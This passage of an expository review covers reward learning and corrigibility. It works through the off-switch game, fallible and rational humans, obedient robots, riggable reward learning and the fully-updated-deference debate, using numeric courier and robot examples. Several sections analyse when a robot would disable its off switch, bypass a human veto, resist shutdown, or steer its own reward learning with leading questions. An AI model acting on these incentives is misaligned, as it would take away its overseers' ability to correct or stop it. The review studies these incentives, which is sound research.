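- In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated system needed 958 random comparisons to predict preferences with 10% error. It needed 563 when it chose comparisons by mutual information and 413 with a method called Boundary Lookahead. Noisier answers raised all three numbers but made careful choice relatively more helpful.
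- Merker and colleagues also choose comparisons by mutual information. Their robot keeps to the neglected features by using a model in which each feature can have more or less influence on each answer.
- Zhou and Biyik make it practical to choose questions for a neural network. The small subspace that holds their posterior consists of the main directions in which the network's parameters moved during training on a few initial comparisons.
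- *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a test of whether language model agents ask people for the facts that matter to a decision. Each task is an optimization problem, so a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan.

### Learning by acting

An agent can also learn about the reward from the results of its own actions. If it always takes the action that looks best under its current mean reward, it may never find out that another is better. Suppose the courier thinks the probability that the customer is strict is 0.8 instead of 0.2. The mean reward is then 5 for Long, 4.8 for Middle and −6 for Short, so the courier takes Long. But Long doesn't cross the garden, so the customer never reacts, and the courier takes Long forever.

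Suppose crossing even one metre shows the courier how the customer feels. Over two deliveries, taking Long twice gives 10. Taking Middle first gives an expected 4.8, then an expected 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 on the second delivery, for a total of 10.8. Middle is therefore worth trying despite its lower expected reward on the first delivery, and each later delivery adds another point to the advantage.

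Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is a simple way to keep exploring. The agent draws one reward function at random from its posterior and acts as if it were correct, so it takes each action with the probability that the action is best. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, analysed it for an agent that sees a noisy reward after every action. With |A| actions and T rounds, its total expected regret grows no faster than a constant times √(|A| T log T), so its average regret per round approaches zero. They also show that if the prior is wrong, the expected regret is at most its value under a correct prior times the largest factor by which the agent's prior understates the probability of any reward function.

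Posterior sampling would work badly for the courier over a few deliveries. It never takes Middle, since Middle isn't best under either garden weight. With probability 0.2 on each delivery, it draws the relaxed customer and takes Short, which earns 11 points less than Long on average. The information gained is then worth one point per delivery, so the courier needs 11 more deliveries to make up the loss. Middle would have provided the same information for a loss of 0.2 points. The algorithms in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) instead maximize expected value plus a bonus for information gained. With any bonus above 0.2 points for learning the garden weight, the courier would choose Middle.

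### A human who teaches

In the paperclip game, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the human can help the robot learn θ. A human who thinks only about the first move makes two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above, and is indifferent at 1/2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this demonstration by an expert and proved that it isn't always the human's best response to a robot that expects it.

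If the human makes two staples, such a robot makes 90 more, for a total reward of 92(1 − θ). If the human makes two paperclips, the total is 92θ. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51 whatever θ is. Making one of each is therefore the human's best move when 51 is at least as large as both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ. This holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, making one of each instead of two staples loses the human 0.02 on the first move but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes next.

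Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because it matters in only about 11% of cases. Most of the benefit comes from watching the human at all. A robot that saw nothing would get an expected 50 from its own move, compared with 67.5 after an ordinary expert demonstration and 67.8 after a teaching one, which is also what a robot that knew θ would get.

Teaching helped more consistently when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration visited several good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot had lower regret after teaching demonstrations, whether the reward had 3 or 10 features. The robot learned best when it expected the human to be fairly good but not perfect.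 A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many rewards that predict the same path.

### When the evidence stops

After the last useful answer, the agent's belief about the reward is fixed, so the theorem applies again. Mindermann et al. and Lindner et al. both use the whole posterior to choose questions but then plan with its mean.

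The agent may still have much to learn about the world. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) adapts a puzzle in which gold worth 10 lies behind one door and a tiger worth −100 behind the other. An expert who knows where the tiger is always opens the right door. An agent that doesn't know but copies the expert by opening a door at once gets −45 on average, ignoring discounting. If it first listens for the tiger, which carries a reward of −1, and always hears correctly, it gets 9.

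The demonstrations never show anyone listening, so Vuorio and colleagues add a prior over the reward for listening. Once the agent acts on its own, it receives no evidence about rewards, so only the mean of that prior affects its behaviour. It still updates its belief about which door hides the tiger and chooses actions that help it find out. When the mean reward for listening was as high as the reward for the gold, the agent listened forever and never opened a door.

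### Agents that steer their own learning

The proof that free answers can't hurt assumed that the agent's possible future beliefs average to its present one. Bayes' rule guarantees this, but a system that learns another way may violate it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses a deliberately absurd example to show what can go wrong. An agent thinks it equally likely that what is good is baking cakes or causing deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which view is right.

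Asking has an expected value of 2, because the agent will then make one cake or cause three deaths depending on the answer. Without asking, it would cause three deaths, for an expected value of 1.5. But an agent that judges its later actions by its current even odds values the cake at 0.5 and the deaths at 1.5, so it wrongly values asking at their average of 1 and doesn't ask. The courier who valued a perfect answer at 5.8 instead of 9 made the same mistake.

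In a subtler case, the agent evaluates its later actions by its later beliefs, as it should, but it already knows that the answer will be "cake". A Bayesian who knew this would already have updated on the answer, but this agent changes its values only when it hears it. It therefore expects 1 from asking and 1.5 from not asking, so it avoids the question. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would be eager to ask, and would even give up some reward to do so.

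Armstrong proposes a rule called conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. This rule isn't quite strong enough. Suppose an agent doesn't yet know which of two options is easier and expects to be told that the harder one is right. The expected probability that each option is right stays at 0.5, but the agent still does better by its own standards if it avoids the message. The rule therefore has to hold conditionally on every fact, such as which option is easier. An agent that satisfies this stronger rule, and judges later actions by its later beliefs, never avoids free information about its values.

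*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change the reward function it expects to learn. In the paper's example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The mother will say "banker", which is worth 10, and the father will say "doctor", which is worth 1. Even if asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child asks her and gets 9 rather than 1. If both parents would say "doctor", the child scores itself higher by asking neither, staying undecided and pursuing the money. In a grid-world version, an agent that did this scored itself at 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1.

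Keeping the average fixed doesn't prevent every form of manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides both which side a chess player plays and which side it should want to win, and the two normally match. If the player can swap the two goals before the toss, each goal still has a probability of 1/2, but the player will swap them because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer a stronger property, that the correct reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. One way to do this is to define the reward as whatever people would have specified if nobody had switched the agent on. They concede that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable.

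A courier could rig the telephone call by asking, "You don't mind about the garden, do you?" Suppose every customer politely says no. A courier with an accurate model of such conversations learns nothing from the reply and takes Middle, for an expected reward of 7.2. But suppose the courier's software treats every reply as 90% reliable, however the courier words the question. The reply then lowers its probability of a strict customer to 0.03 and raises its expected reward for Short to 9.46. If the software can predict the reply, it will choose the leading question over an honest one, which it values at 8.36. The courier then takes Short across the garden, for a true expected reward of 6, less than the 7.2 from taking Middle without a call.

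## Does uncertainty about its objective make a machine defer?

A customer who can switch the courier off has more power over it than one who can only answer the telephone, and the decision to use the switch is also evidence about the reward. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would leave its off switch alone. They start from the theorem that an agent unable to learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the mean reward were certain. Such an agent usually has a reason to disable the switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as their co-author Stuart Russell put it. But if the robot treats a person reaching for the switch as evidence that its plan is bad, it can still learn about its reward, so the theorem does not apply.

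In their game, a robot is considering an action worth u to a human. The human knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the human, for a reward of u
- switch itself off, for a reward of 0
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can allow it (u) or switch the robot off (0)

A rational human allows the action exactly when u is at least 0, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. A robot that doesn't wait should act if E[u] is positive and otherwise switch itself off, which is worth max(E[u], 0). The gain from deferring is therefore

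gain = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

This is a value of information, so it can't be negative. It is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to u being above 0 and some to its being below. For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The next table uses a mean of 0.5.

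| Standard deviation | Chance that the human says no | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.698 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.542 | 0.042 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All four robots have the same mean, so without the human they would all act. The spread of their beliefs affects only how much they gain from letting the human decide. That gain falls by a factor of more than 90 when the standard deviation drops from 1 to 0.25.

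The gain depends on the human having a reason for pressing the switch. Suppose lightning shut the robot down 31% of the time instead. Waiting would be worth 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.35, half as much as waiting for a human who presses the switch equally often. The robot would do better to disable the switch.

### Humans who make mistakes

A car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that deference also depends on how well the human chooses. They model a fallible human with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

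P(human allows the action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u/β))

At β = 0 the human never errs, and as β grows the human's decision approaches a coin toss. When the robot's belief about u is normal, they prove that the gain from deferring is σ² times the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with u, minus |μ| times the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the expected loss if the switch were instead pressed at random with the same probability.

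With this model, the gain from deferring is zero exactly when β = σ²/(2|μ|). For positive μ, the gain is zero if the average of u, weighted by the chance that the human says no, is zero. The normal density contains a factor exp(μu/σ²), and the chance of a no is exp(−u/(2β)) divided by an expression that is the same for u and −u. At this β, the two exponentials cancel. The remaining product is symmetric around zero, so the harm that the human prevents equals the benefit that the human blocks.

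With a mean of 0.5, the robot with a standard deviation of 1 therefore defers when β is below 1. At β = 1, the human would allow an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. The more confident robot, with a standard deviation of 0.25, stops deferring at β = 0.0625, even though a human with that β almost never allows an action worth −1 and allows one worth −0.1 only 17% of the time.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal belief and the formula for human error. They need five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. The robot should act without asking rather than wait when

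P(good) × P(wrongly blocked) × average benefit > P(bad) × P(rightly blocked) × average harm

(The paper misprints this condition, but it follows from the expected values in the proof.) The robot has a reason to bypass the human only if the human sometimes refuses good actions. Mistakenly approving bad actions isn't enough, because a human who approves everything leaves the robot no worse off than if it had acted at once. The formula assumes that, among good actions and among bad ones, the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the stakes. It therefore understates the value of deferring when people err mainly on close calls.

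*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Russell in which an assistant, Rob, may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob first thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. In a second version, the range is −10 to 90. The last column below uses the formula of Wängberg and colleagues, assuming Alice is equally likely to err in either direction.

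| Rob's belief about the value | Book at once | Let a faultless Alice decide | Error rate above which Rob books without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

Neth adds that the mistake could be Rob's rather than Alice's. If Rob's speech recognition confused "yes" and "no" one time in fifty, the more confident Rob would already do better not to ask.

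Designers can't solve this by making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. Exaggerating the noise made the robot more inclined to defer but less useful, because it ignored information about the customer's preferences. The robot was most valuable with the correct posterior. When it had more actions to choose from, the same amount of deference reduced its value more.

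### The same mean, with and without a spread

In these games, the modeller chooses the robot's initial belief. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, instead have the robot learn its belief from the human. The human first sends a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto, and the robot fits a Gaussian process to them. The robot then implements a new option, keeps the current one or lets the human choose between them.

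Benavoli and colleagues reach the same conclusions as the 2016 paper. Deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. If the human is fallible, a robot that is uncertain about its objective defers only in some cases, and a robot that is certain never defers. If asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain won't defer even to a rational human, because it gains nothing from the answer. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalize the robot for asking.

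They also simulated 1,000 humans, each of whom sent 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only the MAP estimate never deferred. Robots that used any of three fuller approximations of the posterior sometimes did, and the differences between those three were fairly small. One of them used the Laplace approximation, whose mean is the MAP estimate by construction. That robot and the MAP robot would therefore make the same choice if neither could ask, and they differ only because one of them also stores a spread. (Benavoli and colleagues interpret any failure to defer as disabling the switch, which is harsh on a robot that keeps the current recipe.)

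### Obedient robots

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives an order before every action instead of a veto afterwards. The human knows the reward weights but may give a bad order, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The main analysis assumes that the robot's choice affects neither the next situation nor the next order. The robot keeps getting evidence but can't influence it, so the theorem applies separately at each step. The robot does best by updating on the order and then taking the action that is optimal for the posterior mean of the weights.

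This robot is certain to obey every order only if the human is rational. When every order is optimal, the latest order is the best action under every weight vector left in the posterior, and so also under their average. When the human sometimes errs, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to recognize the mistakes and disobeys only the bad orders. A robot that always obeyed could never do better than the person giving the orders. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, less rational humans had more to gain from a robot that used its own judgement, but the robot took longer to learn from them.

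Milli and colleagues also tried a maximum-likelihood robot, which ignores the prior and uses the weights that make the orders so far most probable. If the weights are bounded by a generous limit, it follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order best. No robot that plans with a single estimate of the weights is more obedient on the first order. The posterior-mean robot can be less obedient because its prior may outweigh a single order. The maximum-likelihood robot also acts the same way whatever level of human error it assumes, because changing that level only rescales its weights, whereas the posterior-mean robot's actions can depend on the assumed level.

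A wrong list of features does more damage. With irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more than it should but still did better than a blindly obedient one, whereas with missing features it disobeyed too much and could do worse. Suppose a customer orders the courier to take Detour because a baby is asleep beside the other routes. If the courier considers only minutes and gardens, it will treat the order as a mistake, because no garden weight can explain choosing Detour over Long, which is 25 minutes quicker and also crosses no garden.

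The maximum-likelihood robot can sometimes detect this problem. It obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks how often its estimate from a single order would have led it to obey. If that rate is well below 100%, its model of the human is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the version without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

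### Rational humans, and robots that still don't defer

Neth argues that deference can fail even without human error, because a robot may not value learning. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can turn down free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. The usual proof that free information can't hurt also assumes that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and Neth points out that if an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, rejecting information is best in some situation.

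Neth's objections have little force in the simplest off-switch game. A robot that waits for a faultless human gets the larger of u and 0, so waiting is at least as good as acting or shutting down, whatever u is. This is also true for a risk-averse robot, and the robot doesn't have to update its beliefs to let someone switch it off. The objections matter more when the human's answer may be wrong or covers only part of what the robot needs to know.

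The human may also lack facts that the robot has. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when it is assisting a perfectly rational human. For example, suppose that a robot courier can cross a customer's garden. Crossing is worth −5 if the ground is soft and the flower beds contain seedlings, and 1 otherwise. Only the courier knows whether the ground is frozen or soft, only the customer knows whether there are seedlings, and all four combinations are equally likely. The courier can ask for permission but can't describe the ground.

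If the courier always asks, a customer with seedlings has to refuse, because crossing is worth −2 on average. The expected reward is 0.5. If the courier asks only when the ground is soft and crosses frozen ground without asking, the customer's answer is always right and the expected reward is 0.75. Letting the courier describe the ground would remove the need to bypass the customer. But the paper finds that limited communication can make a robot defer less, even though more communication never lowers the expected reward.

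### Fully updated deference

A more general objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and records an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The argument has six premises:

1. An uncertain robot defers because the human's decision carries information about the reward.
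2. The robot can get that information in other ways, such as watching people and asking them questions.
3. Eventually it expects to learn nothing more that is worth the cost.
4. It then maximizes its posterior-mean reward, and an attempt to switch it off no longer changes its mind.
5. A capable robot can foresee this, so it already counts a shutdown today as the loss of everything it would achieve later.
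6. The posterior mean it settles on may be far from what people want.

If all six are true, the robot resists shutdown in the cases where people most need the switch.

In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept the second premise. The human's decision is the only source of information in their game, and they say that if there were others, the robot might disable the switch, learn, and then decide. The courier has the same incentive. Suppose the customer can veto a route and send the courier along the ordinary road, which is worth 0. Proposing Short and accepting a veto is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, more than Middle's 7.2. But learning the customer's taste before choosing a route is worth 9, and after that the veto is worth nothing to the courier.

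In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen (2023) suggests that people who hope uncertainty will make an agent cautious should look instead at how much the agent still expects to learn, and adds that this amount falls to zero over time.

Suppose a robot has 1,000 equally likely candidate rewards, and the best outcome for each is worth 1 under that candidate and 0 under the others. If the robot must choose now, its expected reward is only 0.001. Suppose also that people would achieve 0.3 by themselves after switching it off, whichever candidate is right. A robot that can't learn more should prefer to be switched off. But if it foresees that it could identify the right candidate by giving up 0.1 of reward, it would expect 0.9 from staying on, so it should resist. Adding more candidates lowers the expected reward from guessing but doesn't change the 0.9.

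### What each side concedes

Russell agrees that a robot with no prospect of further information could maximize the mean utility, and that a robot with a fixed, known objective has an incentive to avoid being switched off. He replies that while the robot can still learn more, "keep observing" is itself an action, which the robot can announce and let the human veto. Unless observing is certain to be harmless, the human's response is informative, so the robot should allow the veto.

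This reply is correct if the human is rational, because waiting is then never worse than acting, even when acting means following a long plan to gather evidence and then use it. A fully updated robot would be indifferent to the switch rather than opposed to it. The objection therefore holds only if the robot expects some vetoes to be wrong or expects asking to do some harm. Both are realistic, and a robot whose model is missing features will also mistake correct vetoes for wrong ones.

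Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain, and that it will protect itself now in anticipation of that moment. According to the article, the crux is whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct. Russell thinks this requires a badly chosen prior that gives the truth zero probability. Even then, he adds, if the closest candidate differs from the truth by only 0.1%, so that people get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without the robot.

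Yudkowsky expects every learning rule that anyone can now write down to settle on a mean reward whose maximization would destroy everything people value. Neither his position nor Russell's follows from the theorem, which holds for any posterior, good or bad. Russell's 0.1% is the loss after the robot has optimized the wrong reward, so he is assuming that a small error in the model leads to only a small loss when the robot optimizes it. The do-nothing policies in Beam Rider and Breakout show that the loss may be large. But those games had only a few crude features and little evidence, so they don't show that every learning rule must fail.

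Yudkowsky concedes that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of them, so having a machine learn them is progress towards a machine that people could safely leave in charge. But he thinks this doesn't help build a machine that lets people correct a faulty rule.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of *Active Inverse Reward Design*, doesn't find fully updated deference a very compelling objection. In a comment on michaelcohen's post, Shah gives two other reasons for doubting that uncertainty would make a superintelligent machine safe. It is hard to write a prior that is sure to include the true utility function, and no fact about the world can settle which likelihood to use when turning behaviour into evidence about utility. If both problems disappeared, Shah would be content for the machine to maximize expected utility, although it would then prevent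 people from shutting it down. Shah says it would be "aligned but not corrigible", meaning not open to correction and shutdown.

Shah and Yudkowsky therefore agree about what the fully updated machine does but disagree about whether that behavior is what we should worry about. If the posterior is right, a machine that overrules a mistaken shutdown does what the person would want, like the car that ignores the toddler. But people want an off switch mainly as insurance against a wrong prior or likelihood, and uncertainty within the model can't provide that insurance.

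The limit may be far away. A machine that expected to act for a billion years would lose only a millionth of that time by spending its first thousand years learning. Meanwhile, its designers may find a better prior or a better model of human error, but the machine would have to accept the improvement. A machine that follows its current learning rule has the same reason to protect that rule as any other agent has to protect a fixed objective.

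### Deference by other means

*The Off-Switch Game* also presupposes a machine that already tries to maximize the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem and proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the machine a small set of separate utilities and proves that they are sufficient for corrigibility in a one-step game with private information. One part of the construction checks that the machine shuts down if it waits and the human says "off".

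Paul Christiano has suggested training machines directly to defer. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes his idea, rewarding deference and penalizing shutdown avoidance could plausibly make corrigibility a stable result of training. The paper concludes that whether uncertainty makes a machine defer depends on how well calibrated the machine is and on where else it can get information. It adds that a machine can't infer both a person's reward and their rationality from behaviour without normative assumptions. If someone presses the off switch, the machine needs such an assumption to tell whether the person is correcting it or making a mistake.

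A machine may also have an incentive to cause its own shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents that meet a few mild-looking conditions. The theorems suggest that such agents will often try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button or get them to press it, even when they must sacrifice something else they value. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds both kinds of interference to a signalling game, where the robot may block a shutdown instruction or issue one itself. Besides uncertainty, its title lists two requirements: incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, and non-Archimedean utilities, under which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another.

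Thornley's own proposal also uses incomplete preferences. The agent would have no preference between running for longer and running for less time, so it would gain nothing by giving something up to keep the button from being pressed. *The Veto Variable* points out that such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its objective.
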